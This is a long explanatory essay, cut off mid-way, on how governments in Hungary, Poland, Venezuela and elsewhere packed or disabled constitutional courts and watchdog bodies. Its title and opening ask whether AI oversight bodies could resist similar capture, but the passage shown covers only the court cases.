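# How governments capture constitutional courts and watchdog bodies, and whether AI oversight bodies could resist it

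## What constitutional courts and watchdog bodies are for, and what it means to capture them

Constitutional courts, election commissions and audit offices are public bodies that check the people who govern. The court can annul laws that conflict with the constitution, the commission runs elections, and the audit office examines how ministries spend public money. Since the late 1990s, elected governments in Venezuela, Hungary, Poland and several other countries have taken control of such bodies or stopped them from working, mostly through statutes, appointments and budgets. This is part of a wider process usually called democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens democracy, mostly through formally legal steps. AI oversight bodies are institutions that test, license, audit or can restrain developers of advanced AI systems. They face a similar risk because they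 too have to check actors with the means, and often the motive, to make those checks ineffective.

### What the bodies do, and who stands above them

A constitutional court checks whether the laws parliament passes breach the constitution. A law can be challenged by, for example, a group of legislators, a lower court or, in some countries, any citizen. If the judges find that it conflicts with the constitution, they strike it down. The United States leaves this work to its ordinary courts, while much of Europe gives it to a separate court that does little else. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) cites a count in which the share of constitutions providing for such review rose from 38% in 1951 to 83% by 2011.

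An election commission keeps the register of voters, accepts or rejects candidates, organises the count and declares who won. An audit office, whose head many countries call the auditor general or comptroller, checks whether ministries spent money lawfully and for the purposes parliament approved, and publishes its findings. It usually cannot punish anyone, so it depends on legislators, prosecutors and journalists to act on its reports.

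Constitutional courts and watchdog bodies have no ordinary superior. A minister can overrule a civil servant, and the losing side in a trial can appeal to a higher court, but nobody inside the country may order a constitutional court to reach a different result, and no minister may tell the auditors what to find. An institution in this position can be called a "guardian body". It has no superior because one would most likely come from the government or the parliamentary majority, the people it scrutinizes. *Guarantor Institutions* (Khaitan 2021) quotes the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who argued that these people cannot guard the constitution against themselves because they have the "best legal chance as well as the strongest political motive to violate the constitution". The drawback is that if the wrong people gain control of a guardian body, no one above it can correct it.

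### The usual protections

Its independence therefore depends on rules about its members and its money. Judges who serve a single long term outlast the parliament that appointed them and have no reappointment to seek. Staggered terms, which end in different years, keep any one parliament from filling every seat. On a court of fifteen judges who serve nine years each, with vacancies spread evenly, a parliament that sits for four years fills six or seven seats, short of the eight that make a majority. A government that wins a second election makes its eighth appointment in its fifth year, so staggering delays a majority by roughly one election.

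Many countries also require a supermajority, often two thirds of parliament, to appoint a judge or commissioner, so the governing party has to choose someone the opposition will accept. The rule does not constrain a party that holds two thirds of the seats. If no party does, a post can stay vacant until one side concedes. Removal protection limits dismissal to stated causes, such as misconduct. A separate budget, which the body negotiates directly with parliament, makes it harder for a finance minister to deprive the body of funds.

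These rules are only as durable as the law that contains them, so if a simple majority can amend that law, it can remove the protections. Khaitan therefore advises constitution drafters that it is often unwise to entrench a principle in the constitution without also entrenching the body that enforces it, because a hostile government that cannot change the principle can still weaken or abolish the enforcer.

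### Why constitutions create guardian bodies

In the classical theory of checks and balances, a legislature makes law, an executive carries it out, courts apply it, and each branch is supposed to restrain the others. The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet thinks political parties undermined this design. When one party runs the government and holds the majority in parliament, he argues, the traditional branches may no longer be enough to preserve constitutional democracy. In *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy* (2020), he traces the case for separate bodies to a particular kind of conflict of interest. Election law is the clearest example, because the legislators who write the rules also run for office under them.

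In *The New Fourth Branch*, Tushnet (2021) takes the best-known form of a fourth branch from South Africa, where Chapter Nine of the constitution groups the Auditor-General, the Electoral Commission, the Human Rights Commission and others as "State Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy". The constitution's layout presents them as a branch on a par with Parliament and the President, but layout alone does not achieve much. Venezuela's constitution lists five branches, including an electoral power under the National Electoral Council and a citizen power that includes the comptroller, and its top judges serve twelve-year terms. Yet according to *Branches of Power*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), the separation of powers is effectively absent in practice.

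In Khaitan's account, some constitutional rules enforce themselves because powerful people want them kept. A parliamentary majority, for example, hardly needs help to ensure that majority votes count. Other rules, such as those protecting the opposition's rights, restrain powerful people, who have both the reason and the ability to frustrate them. Khaitan defines a "guarantor institution" as a constitutional body built to give one such rule a credible and lasting guarantee.

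Khaitan argues that courts can't do all of this work because they act by issuing judgments, and mostly rely on the executive to carry them out. Running an election takes staff, buildings and ballot boxes, so the guarantee needs a body outside the government that can do the physical work itself. This dependence on the government also matters for capture, because the government can refuse to do any task that a guardian body leaves to it.

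Khaitan and Tushnet disagree about what such bodies protect. Tushnet confines the category to bodies that protect constitutional democracy, whereas Khaitan would include Iran's Council of Guardians, which guarantees the commitment to an Islamic state. As that example shows, a well-protected body is not necessarily a democratic one. Tushnet (2018), in *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, uses a South African anti-corruption inquiry to argue that these bodies must combine independence from other political actors with some accountability to them. Khaitan specifies that they need independence from those who would frustrate the rule a body protects, and accountability to those who want it kept, such as opposition parties, civil society and independent media.

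### Capture, disabling and ordinary politics

Capture means bringing a guardian body under the control of the people it is supposed to check, while it keeps its name and formal powers. A captured court still decides cases, but the government can count on winning the important ones. Disabling means stopping the body from acting without first controlling its members, by changing its rules, cutting its funding, denying it access or disobeying it. The judges on a disabled court may all be independent, but their rulings come too late or never take effect. Both are narrower than backsliding, which also covers things like pressure on the press and election districts that favour one party.

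Landau and Dixon similarly distinguish "packing" a court, which targets its membership, from "curbing" it, which targets its powers or resources. Packing mostly serves to capture a court and curbing mostly serves to disable it, but each can have the other effect. Leaving seats vacant until a court lacks a quorum, the smallest number of members who can validly decide, targets its membership but shuts it down. A threat to cut a court's powers or funds can frighten independent judges into compliance.

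Abolishing a body is simpler than capturing it, but rarer. Abolition is done openly, and the government then has to explain why the body is gone. Scheppele (2018) notes in *Autocratic Legalism* that recent autocrats repurpose the institutions they inherit rather than abolish them. A familiar body reassures voters and foreign observers, and Khaitan warns that a captured guarantor can lend legitimacy to the destruction of the rule it should protect.

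Capture is hard to distinguish from lawful political influence. In a democracy, it is reasonable for elected politicians to have a say in choosing judges. *How to detect abusive constitutional practices* (2024) compares Germany and Poland. German ministers take part in running the judiciary to give courts democratic legitimacy and keep them accountable. When Poland's executive sought a comparable role, many people feared that it wanted to neutralise the courts.

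If capture is defined by intent, it is hard to identify, because governments seldom announce bad intentions. The rules for selecting judges are easier to observe. O'Donohue (2026), in *How Courts Undermine Democracy*, finds the danger in appointment rules that concentrate power in one actor or group. People outside the government can also capture a court, which then acts independently of elected leaders and still damages democracy. It is therefore better to ask first whether the power to appoint is concentrated than what the motive was, though the answer will not settle every case. A party that keeps winning fair elections under unchanged rules may end up having appointed most of a court, which is a reason to worry about the rules but only weak evidence that the party planned to capture it.

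### Both sides say they are defending the constitution

Almost nobody in these disputes admits to attacking a court. In Poland, the two sides were still openly fighting over the Constitutional Tribunal in November 2026. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) describes how each claims to defend the rule of law. The government says it is repairing a tribunal that its predecessors packed, while the president and the right-wing opposition say the government is acting outside the constitution.

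An outsider cannot tell who is right from the form of a measure. Dixon and Landau (2022) point out in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that amendments, statutes and changes in executive practice are used both to erode constitutions and to restore them. Tushnet (2021) goes further in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* and argues that almost any constitutional change can be a reform in one setting and do damage in another.

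A rule that does little harm in one democracy can be dangerous in another, as Scheppele's example from election law shows. American politicians draw district boundaries to favour their own party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations. German districts may be up to 15% larger or smaller than the average, which does little harm because seats are shared out proportionally, and this corrects the national result. A government that combines American line-drawing with German variation in size, without the safeguards of either, can steal an election with rules copied from two sound democracies. The rules therefore need to be judged as a whole and by their effect, above all on whether the government can still lose.

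### Why a new majority goes for these bodies early

Scheppele uses the term "autocratic legalism" for leaders' use of an election victory, together with constitutional and legal change, to serve an illiberal agenda. The political scientist Javier Corrales coined the phrase to describe Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. The method relies on laws that parliament passes by the correct procedure but that violate the constitution. The remedy is for a court to annul them, so a government planning many such laws has reason to capture the court first. Loyal officials appointed early may also keep their seats after the government loses power, because long terms and protection from removal shelter them as well as independent officials.

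Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, reaches the same conclusion from the history of coups. Now that open seizures of power have fallen out of favour, would-be autocrats amend or replace the constitution to make themselves hard to remove and to "disable or pack courts and other accountability institutions". Elections continue, but the opposition competes at a greater disadvantage. Landau (2018) listed leaders and parties that replaced the whole constitution after coming to power, including Chávez in 1999, Rafael Correa of Ecuador in 2008 and Hungary's Fidesz party in 2011.

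But the court is not always the first target. Scheppele claims the pattern only for "some" of these leaders, and counts Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Russia's Vladimir Putin among those who spent years in office before their plans for structural change became clear. Versteeg's *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (2026) treats attacks on courts as responses to unwelcome rulings, which suggests that governments are retaliating more than following a timetable. IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that such attacks are more likely once other checks have weakened, and Freedom House's *Foundations of Freedom* relays the same finding.

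These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because in some countries the other checks are weak from the start. Scheppele (2023), in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, observes that where parliament has a single chamber and chooses the government, as in Hungary, the separation of powers depends mostly on the courts. A party that wins a majority in such a parliament faces few other checks.

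### Three governments and their majorities

How far a party can go in capturing courts and watchdog bodies by formal means depends on how many legislative seats it holds, which has varied widely among Hungary, Poland and Venezuela. All three countries have also changed a lot recently. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) records the election that ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. In Venezuela, a US military operation ended Nicolás Maduro's presidency.

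| | Hungary | Poland | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | Fidesz, with its Christian Democrat ally KDNP | Law and Justice (PiS) | Chávez's movement, later the United Socialist Party (PSUV) |
| Leaders | Viktor Orbán, prime minister | Jarosław Kaczyński, party leader; Andrzej Duda, president | Hugo Chávez, then from 2013 Nicolás Maduro, presidents |
| Years in power | 2010–2026 | 2015–2023 | From 1999, after Chávez's election in 1998 |
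| Majority | 68% of seats on 53% of the vote in 2010, enough to amend the constitution alone; two thirds again in early 2026 | Outright majority, but too few votes to amend the constitution | 95% of seats in the 1999 constituent assembly on 60% of the vote; lost the legislature in 2015; later dominant again |
| How its rule ended or changed | Lost the election of 12 April 2026; Péter Magyar of the Tisza party became prime minister on 9 May | A coalition under Donald Tusk took over after the 2023 election; Karol Nawrocki, a president aligned with PiS, took office in August 2025 | Maduro's presidency ended on 3 January 2026; Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez took over, and the party kept its hold on the assembly |
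| Sources | Scheppele; Wahl | Landau and Dixon; Szczerbiak | Scheppele; Landau and Dixon; EUAA |

Orbán's party, Fidesz, could rewrite Hungary's constitution whenever a court or a clause stood in its way. Poland's Law and Justice party could not, and Landau and Dixon note that it therefore relied heavily on control of the Constitutional Tribunal, which could approve statutes of doubtful constitutionality. The power to amend Hungary's constitution has now passed to Tisza, which won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, a larger share than Fidesz won in 2010.

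## Changing who sits on the court

A constitutional court decides by majority vote, so a government controls its judgments once it can rely on more than half of the judges. *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) collects attempts from around the world to gain this control, in which governments add judges, remove judges, or replace sitting judges. The paper counts any of these changes as court packing if it departs from established constitutional norms, if politicians rather than chance bring it about, and if it creates a new majority or weakens the old one. Under this definition, a president who fills a seat after an ordinary death or retirement is not packing the court, even if the appointment changes the majority.

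### The levers

Nomination rules determine whose consent a candidate needs. Often a committee proposes a candidate and parliament then votes. When one party has enough seats to win that vote alone, its opponents can block a candidate only at the proposal stage. Changing the rules for that stage removes no sitting judge and attracts little notice, but it affects how every later vacancy is filled.

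Eligibility rules work similarly. Hungary makes ministers and party leaders wait four years before they can join the court. Szente (2016) points out in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court* that the wait does not apply to ordinary members of parliament. In 2011, one of them moved straight to the bench. When a more recent candidate, Csaba Hende, did not qualify, parliament amended the law to make him eligible, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group.

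Changing the number of seats is the most common method. Kosař and Šipulová suspect that governments like adding seats because it looks compatible with the rule of law, since every sitting judge stays and only the weight of each vote shrinks. Cutting seats visibly pushes judges out and can create a backlog of cases. Nearly all the reductions Kosař and Šipulová found reversed an earlier enlargement.

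A government can quickly remove judges it inherited by shortening terms or lowering the retirement age. These changes affect the highest courts most because their judges are older. It can also keep the judges it chose in place by lengthening terms or raising age limits. Hungary's government cut the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, and then lifted the age limit on the Constitutional Court, which it had largely filled by that time.

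Governments usually need to accuse judges of something, such as misconduct or a crime, to dismiss them, though El Salvador's new legislature removed a whole constitutional bench in 2021. Often a threat is enough. In 2004 Hugo Chávez got three justices of Venezuela's electoral chamber to resign by threatening them with removal or prosecution. An attractive offer can also get a judge to leave, and is harder to detect. In 1965 Arthur Goldberg left the US Supreme Court to become ambassador to the United Nations, and President Lyndon Johnson gave the empty seat to a close friend, Abe Fortas.

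A court's president has one vote, like every other judge, but may also decide which judges hear which cases. In 2017 the president of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, who sided with the government, put her vice-president on compulsory leave for the last months of his term, which stopped him from voting on cases even though he kept his title.

### Counting to a majority

Suppose a court has N seats and k of its judges are friendly to the government. The government adds m seats and fills them all with friends. It now has k + m votes on a court of N + m, and it has a majority if k + m is more than half of N + m. Doubling both sides and simplifying gives

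m > N − 2k

The right-hand side is the number by which the other judges outnumber the friendly ones. Adding a friendly judge reduces that gap by one. Removing an opponent without a replacement does the same, so the formula also gives the number of seats a government would have to cut. Replacing an opponent with a friendly judge reduces the gap by two. On a court of eleven with three friendly judges, the gap is five, so the government needs six new seats, six removals or three replacements. Forcing opponents to retire and replacing them therefore requires the fewest changes.

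The formula also shows how many friendly judges a government must already have on the court for an enlargement of a given size to complete a majority. The table applies it this way to enlargements that Kosař and Šipulová describe.

| Court | Seats before and after | Friends needed among the judges already there |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Supreme Court, 1990 | 5 to 9 | 1 |
| United States, Supreme Court, 1937 (proposed, then defeated) | 9 to 15 | 2 |
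| Venezuela, Supreme Tribunal, 2004 | 20 to 32 | 5 |
| Turkey, Constitutional Court, 2010 | 11 to 17 | 3 |
| Poland, Supreme Court, 2017 | 81 to 120 | 22 |
| Hungary, Constitutional Court, 2011 | 11 to 15 | 4 |

When Argentina's president Carlos Menem enlarged the court, he needed only one ally among the five existing justices to secure a majority. Hungary's enlargement was the smallest relative to the court's size, so its government needed allies in more than a third of the existing seats.

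In practice, a government may not need a majority of the whole court. Many courts divide their judges into chambers, so it may need a majority only in the chamber that decides election cases or constitutional questions. Where a court can annul a law only by a supermajority, a large enough minority of friendly judges can block the annulment.

### Why governments do not simply wait

On a court of fifteen judges with evenly staggered nine-year terms, a seat falls vacant every 0.6 years, so a new government would need 4.8 years to appoint a majority of eight. Until then, the judges it inherited would rule on everything it passed. Fidesz adopted a new constitution within a year of taking office, when it would have appointed only one or two judges at that rate.

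Longer terms make a new government wait longer to appoint a majority of the court. If the fifteen judges serve twelve years each, a seat opens every 0.8 years and the eighth opens after 6.4 years. A government that fills a court and then lengthens the terms adds more than a year and a half to its successors' wait.

### Hungary, 2010 to 2014

Hungary's Constitutional Court had eleven judges when it was set up in 1989. They served nine years and could win one further term. A committee with one member from each parliamentary group proposed the candidates, and parliament elected them by a two-thirds majority. According to Halmai (2018), equal representation on the committee weakened the hold of the larger parties, because a judge needed the backing of most parties as well as two thirds of the members of parliament. In practice, this led to bargaining more than neutrality. Most judges came from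 one side or the other, and Szente counts only two or three in the court's history whom all the parties put forward. When Fidesz took office, the court had four judges nominated by the left, four by the right, one compromise candidate and two empty seats.

Fidesz first changed the committee that nominates judges. In June 2010 it used its two-thirds majority to amend the constitution so that parties held places on the committee in proportion to their seats in parliament. Fidesz could then both nominate and elect judges without any opposition votes. Hungary's president, László Sólyom, who had been the court's first president, vetoed the change, but parliament passed it again unaltered. That July parliament elected István Stumpf to one of the two vacant seats, and Mihály Bihari took the other.

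In 2011 Hungary's parliament raised the number of judges on the constitutional court from eleven to fifteen. The official reason was workload, since the court was about to start hearing individuals' complaints about rights violations. Parliament elected five judges in June, and they took office on 1 September. Four filled the new seats, and the fifth appears to have replaced László Trócsányi, who had left the court.

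Parliament also took from the judges the power to choose the court's president. It amended the old constitution to do this, even though the new one would take effect just months later. Szente sees a political motive in the hurry, because the judges could otherwise have elected their own president for another three years.

From January 2012, judges served a single twelve-year term. Szente counts this as the one improvement in the series, because it ended re-election. Three Hungarian rights groups agreed on that point in their *Opinion on the new Constitutional Court Act of Hungary* (2012), but found two gaps. Judges could still hope for a senior state post afterwards, and if parliament failed to elect a successor, the old judge stayed on. Any party with more than a third of the seats could therefore keep a sympathetic judge in place indefinitely by blocking replacements.

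Ordinary retirements did the rest. In early 2013 Bihari and András Holló, a nominee of the left, left the court, and László Salamon and Imre Juhász replaced them. In December parliament abolished the age limit of 70, so the judges it had chosen could serve out their twelve years however old they were. Three more arrived in the autumn of 2014. The names and dates come from the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015), and they give this count:

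| Date | Seats | Judges the governing parties chose alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2010 | 11, two of them vacant | 0 |
| End of 2010 | 11 | 2 |
| September 2011 | 15 | 7 |
| End of 2012 | 15 | 7 |
| April 2013 | 15 | 8 |
| End of 2014 | 15 | 11 |

"Alone" means that the governing parties needed no other votes. The far-right party Jobbik also backed two of these judges. In *Court-Packing Accomplished*, Szente (2023) reports that every judge has been a governing-party nominee since 2016. But Fidesz lacked a two-thirds majority between 2015 and 2018, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee notes that four of the judges on the court in June 2026 had also received votes from part of the opposition.

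In the formula's terms, Fidesz had k = 2 on a court of N = 11 at the end of 2010, a gap of seven. An immediate majority would have required eight new seats, but Fidesz created only four. By September 2011 it had seven of the fifteen judges, which reduced the gap to one. Juhász then replaced Holló, giving Fidesz a majority of eight.

The four extra seats gave Fidesz a majority on the court about a year and a half earlier than it would otherwise have had one, and that period included the run-up to the 2014 election. If the court had stayed at eleven judges and everything else had happened as it did, Fidesz would have chosen three of them by September 2011, four by April 2013 and seven by the end of 2014, reaching a majority that autumn. The change to the nominating rule mattered more, because under the old committee none of these judges could have reached a vote without support from other parties.

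Two studies examined whether the judges voted as the government hoped, which the count of who chose them does not measure. In one, the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee picked 23 politically important decisions from September 2011 to September 2014 and assessed whether each served the government's probable interests. They judged that none of the ten decisions made before the new judges became the majority did so, and that ten of the thirteen made afterwards did.

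That is a striking change, but the groups were critics of the government and chose the cases themselves. The law also changed at the same time. In March 2013 parliament wrote into the constitution several provisions that the court had struck down, so the judges had fewer legal grounds to resist.

Szente avoided the selection problem by examining all 37 constitutional reviews between 2010 and 2014 in which the full court split. Excluding Bihari, who had first joined the court as a Socialist nominee, judges elected under the new rules sided with the government 81% of the time. Judges from the left voted against the government 85% of the time, so the new judges were not the only ones who voted along partisan lines.

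Judges were not automatically loyal either. István Balsai supported the government in 97% of these cases, but Stumpf, a minister in Orbán's first government, did so in only 45%. So Fidesz could not rely on judges' party ties. After July 2010, six of the eleven judges owed their current seats to the right, but that October the court annulled a 98% tax on large severance payments.

Szente's figures also allow k to be counted by votes, including only judges who sided with the government in more than half of their cases. By this count, the government had one reliable judge in 2010, six from September 2011 and eight from April 2013. The count excludes Stumpf and includes Barnabás Lenkovics, whom the right had nominated years earlier. It is rough, because the figures average each judge's votes over the whole period. But counting by appointment also dates the government's majority to April 2013,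 so that date is fairly safe.

*Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) reports that Hungary's new parliament voted in July 2026 to restore the judges' nine-year terms and age limit, and to let them choose the court's president again.

### Venezuela, 2004 to 2022

In Venezuela, constitutional cases go to a chamber of the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, the highest court for all cases, rather than to a separate constitutional court. The tribunal's other chambers handle electoral, civil, criminal, administrative and social cases.

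In 2004 the number of justices rose from 20 to 32. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, finds that the new seats and the political appointments that followed gave Chávez a dependable majority. By the formula, he needed only five allies among the original 20 justices, because those five and twelve new appointees would make 17 of 32. According to Kosař and Šipulová, Chávez arranged the enlargement so that he had a majority in every chamber, including the electoral one.

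The next changes replaced justices without changing the size of the court. In 2010 and again in 2015, according to the International Commission of Jurists, the governments of Chávez and Maduro forced justices into early retirement and appointed successors so that future parliamentary majorities could not influence the court's composition. Thirteen justices retired early ahead of the parliamentary election of 6 December 2015. The Venezuelan journalist Héctor Antolínez recounts an accusation that a fellow justice had pressed them to leave so that the outgoing assembly, which the ruling party controlled, could name their successors. The opposition won two thirds of the seats, and the outgoing assembly appointed the successors in the last week of December. One of them, Calixto Ortega, had just won a seat in the incoming assembly for the ruling party, but he never took it up because the outgoing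 assembly appointed him to the constitutional chamber first.

Replacing one friendly justice with another doesn't change k in the seat formula, but it delays the next vacancy. With twelve-year terms, a government that retires its own appointees early and replaces them on its last day in control of the legislature can keep its majority on the court past several elections.

In January 2022 the assembly cut the tribunal from 32 justices to 20. The stated aim was to make the justice system more efficient and effective, and Maduro had called for a new system without the "vices" of the old one. The assembly appointed the twenty justices in April. Antolínez counts sixteen with visible ties to the ruling party and twelve who had sat on the previous tribunal. Those twelve were a majority of the new court, though they would have filled only three eighths of the seats on the old one.

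The constitutional chamber changed least. Four of its five members had already been justices, and the fifth, Tania D'Amelio, was a former ruling-party legislator who came directly from the election commission. The reform therefore did little to achieve its stated aim of breaking with the old tribunal. It also gave the ruling party's appointees more time by extending terms due to expire in 2026 and 2027, which the International Commission of Jurists calls unconstitutional.

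### Turkey and Mexico

Turkey enlarged its Constitutional Court from eleven judges to seventeen through constitutional amendments that voters approved in a 2010 referendum, though Kosař and Šipulová date the enlargement to 2012. A government that already has three allies on such a court can gain a majority by filling the six new seats with allies. A referendum gives an enlargement a popular mandate that Hungary's and Venezuela's lacked, but it doesn't prevent this, because voters can approve the number of seats without any say in who fills them.

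In 2025 Mexico began replacing its judges by popular election, and it filled the entire Supreme Court in a single vote. Filling every seat at once removes the protection of staggered terms, because whoever does best in that election can take the whole bench without waiting years for vacancies. Popular election also moves the contest over nominations to an earlier stage. Few voters can assess dozens of unfamiliar lawyers, so much depends on who draws up the list of candidates and who can tell supporters which names to mark.

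### Testing the defences

Governments rarely present such changes as a bid for control. Kosař and Šipulová list the justifications they usually give: a transition from dictatorship, widespread corruption among judges, an unrepresentative court, inefficiency, or earlier packing by the other side. The last three come up most in the cases here. Kosař and Šipulová judge a change by asking whether its aim is acceptable, and then whether the government pursued it in an acceptable way. They refuse to judge it by guessing at motives or by waiting to see how the new judges behave.

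The democratic argument for changing a court's membership starts from a real problem. Unelected judges can annul laws passed by elected legislators, and elections influence a court mainly through appointments. In the United States, justices serve for life and vacancies depend on deaths and well-timed resignations, so a majority can wait a long time to appoint one. The argument is weaker where judges serve fixed terms, because vacancies arise on a schedule.

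One test of such a reform is whether it gives the next majority the same chance to appoint judges. Hungary's did not, because twelve-year terms with no age limit would have made a later government wait longer than the old rules did. Hungary's parliament also came to elect the head of the constitutional court, as Germany's does, but Szente argues that Hungary's governing parties could choose one without compromise.

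In 2012 the Hungarian government also told the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that the larger court and the ban on re-election guaranteed judges' independence, and that the rules for electing judges had not changed. It had a point about the ban on re-election, but the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Comments on the Response of the Hungarian Government* (2012) accused it of getting the facts wrong. Although parliament still elected judges by a two-thirds vote, it had rewritten the nominating procedure in 2010, over the president's veto. The group found it "especially cynical" to present the extra seats as a safeguard when, combined with the new procedure, they let the majority fill the court with its own candidates.

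Claims about efficiency are easier to check, because a backlog leaves records. When Franklin Roosevelt proposed up to six new justices in 1937, he said the Supreme Court could not keep up with its work, and the Court quickly refuted him. Hungary had a better argument about workload, since individual complaints did come to make up most of its court's decisions, as Szente shows. But the same reforms abolished the right of any citizen to challenge any law, which had brought the court much of its earlier work.

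Venezuela's changes to the size of its top court are hard to defend on grounds of efficiency. The assembly cited efficiency when it cut the tribunal to 20 justices in 2022. It restored the number to 32 in May 2026, and the International Commission of Jurists reports that the stated reason was to speed up proceedings.

A government that only wants more judges to handle the workload can also spread the new appointments over time. Kosař and Šipulová cite the Czech Supreme Administrative Court, which grew from 13 judges in 2003 to 33 in 2020. Several presidents and justice ministers took part, and each addition needed the consent of the court's chief justice, so no single government could have taken over the court that way. Hungary could have filled two of its four new seats after the 2014 election, or left the old nominating committee in place for all of them. Either choice would have dealt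 with the workload, and the second would have kept the opposition's say in every appointment.

The claim that the other side packed the court first is the hardest to dismiss, because it is sometimes true. Some judges on Hungary's old court did consistently vote with the parties that had nominated them. But they were appointed under a rule that gave both camps a say, and filling eleven of the fifteen seats with one camp's judges goes well beyond correcting a bias.

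Retaliation also invites more retaliation. Argentina's Supreme Court went to seven justices in 1958, back to five in 1966, up to nine in 1990 and down to five again in 2006. Kosař and Šipulová therefore accept a response to earlier packing only if it is proportionate. In Poland in 2015, the outgoing parliament chose five judges for the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that would not open until after the election. Law and Justice won the election and had a valid complaint about those two seats, but it filled all five.

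## Stopping a court from working without replacing its judges

Law and Justice won Poland's parliamentary election on 25 October 2015 with 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. It could now pass any statute, but it could not amend the constitution, which gives the fifteen judges of the Constitutional Tribunal nine-year terms. But the constitution leaves the Tribunal's organisation and procedure to ordinary statute. Over the next fourteen months, the party used such statutes, together with an allied president and control of the official gazette, to keep the Tribunal from checking new laws. Throughout that period, most of the sitting judges were appointees of earlier parliaments.

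### Ten judges for five seats

The trouble started under the previous government, led by the centrist Civic Platform. In 2013 President Bronisław Komorowski sent the Sejm a bill on the Tribunal that would have let universities, courts and the bar put forward candidates, but MPs removed that part. On 12 May 2015, two days after Komorowski came second in the first round of the presidential election, the Civic Platform MP Robert Kropiwnicki proposed a transitional clause that brought forward the election of judges for every seat due to fall vacant that year. In *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015*, Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed (2016) quote his explanation that a new parliament would not elect judges before February or March, and that the Tribunal might meanwhile have too few to sit. They wrote for the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had warned against this clause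 and later opposed Law and Justice's laws too.

The clause covered five seats. Three judges' terms ended on 6 November, six days before the new Sejm first met, and two more ended on 2 and 8 December. The old Sejm had filled all five seats at its last session, on 8 October.

Andrzej Duda, Law and Justice's candidate, had beaten Komorowski and become president in August. He refused to swear in any of the five judges. Law and Justice MPs had challenged the clause at the Tribunal two days before the parliamentary election, but they withdrew the challenge on 10 November, after winning. A week later Civic Platform MPs filed an identical challenge to their own party's law, presumably because a ruling was now the best hope for at least some of its judges.

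Without waiting for that ruling, the new majority amended the act on 19 November to allow a fresh round of elections, and on 25 November it declared the October elections void. On 30 November the Tribunal told the Sejm not to elect any judges until the Tribunal had decided the case. The Sejm elected five new judges on 2 December, and Duda swore in four of them at 1:30 the next morning, hours before the Tribunal ruled. He swore in the fifth on 9 December.

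The Tribunal held that each Sejm fills the seats that fall vacant during its own term, so both parliaments had overreached.

| Seats | Elected in October | Elected in December | Whose election was valid, on the Tribunal's rule | Who sat from January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, vacant from 6 November | Roman Hauser, Andrzej Jakubecki, Krzysztof Ślebzak | Henryk Cioch, Lech Morawski, Mariusz Muszyński | The October judges | Nobody |
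| Two, vacant from 2 and 8 December | Bronisław Sitek, Andrzej Sokala | Piotr Pszczółkowski, Julia Przyłębska | The December judges | The December judges |

The Tribunal also said that the president has a duty to take judges' oaths without delay. Duda still would not swear in Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak. The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, at first gave all five December judges employee status but no cases. He admitted Pszczółkowski and Przyłębska to the bench on 12 January 2016, which brought the number of working judges to twelve.

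### Law and Justice's claim to the seats

The Tribunal's ruling upheld Law and Justice's complaint about the two December seats, and the Venice Commission's *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* (2016) likewise traced the conflict to the previous Sejm. The party also pointed out that if all five October judges had sat, the old majority would have chosen 14 of the 15 members. It argued that custom forbade such appointments, because in 1997 an outgoing majority had left three seats for its successor to fill. It also complained that Tribunal judges had helped draft the 2015 act and so were judging their own work.

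The last two points are weak. One occasion is hardly enough to establish a custom, and Rzepliński and the two other judges who had advised on the act withdrew from the case. The figure of 14 out of 15 is harder to answer. The Venice Commission replied that judges do not represent the party that elected them, and objected to government charts that coloured them like parliamentary groups. But it also recommended that Poland one day require a qualified majority to elect judges, thereby conceding that a party that wins two elections can fill most of the bench when a simple majority is enough.

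Szczerbiak reports that the party also argued that the Tribunal exceeded its powers by ruling on the three November seats. This argument has some merit. On 7 January 2016 the Tribunal itself declined to review the Sejm's resolutions electing and "un-electing" judges, reasoning that they were not legal norms. It had ruled only on the statutes behind them. But if the October election to those three seats had a valid basis, there were no vacancies for the December election to fill.

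The party's case does not justify its remedy. Law and Justice's own challenge was already scheduled for a hearing on 25 November, and an identical challenge filed by Civic Platform won back the two December seats. Law and Justice took five seats instead of waiting for a ruling. Maria Skóra's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (Review of Democracy, 2026) calls the two premature appointments a pretext for seizing the Tribunal.

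### The law of 22 December

The empty seats had already limited what the Tribunal could decide. When it reviewed the November amendment on 9 December, it had ten judges, two of whom had withdrawn from the case, and a full bench needed nine. The Tribunal thought the Sejm's haste might justify departing from a 2013 precedent, but only a full bench could do that, so the question went undecided.

Six days later Law and Justice MPs submitted a much broader bill. A Sejm committee worked on it for 14 hours in one sitting, the Sejm passed it the next day, and the Senate approved it at about four in the morning on Christmas Eve. Its main rules were these:

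- A full bench needed 13 of the 15 judges instead of nine, and the full bench would now hear most challenges from MPs and other state bodies.
- A full bench could rule only by a two-thirds majority.
- The Tribunal had to schedule such challenges in the order in which they arrived, without exceptions.
- A full-bench hearing could not take place until six months after the parties received notice of it, apart from a few types of case.

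The act also let the president and the justice minister start disciplinary proceedings against judges, and gave the Sejm the final vote on any dismissal. In January the Sejm cut the Tribunal's budget by about 10%.

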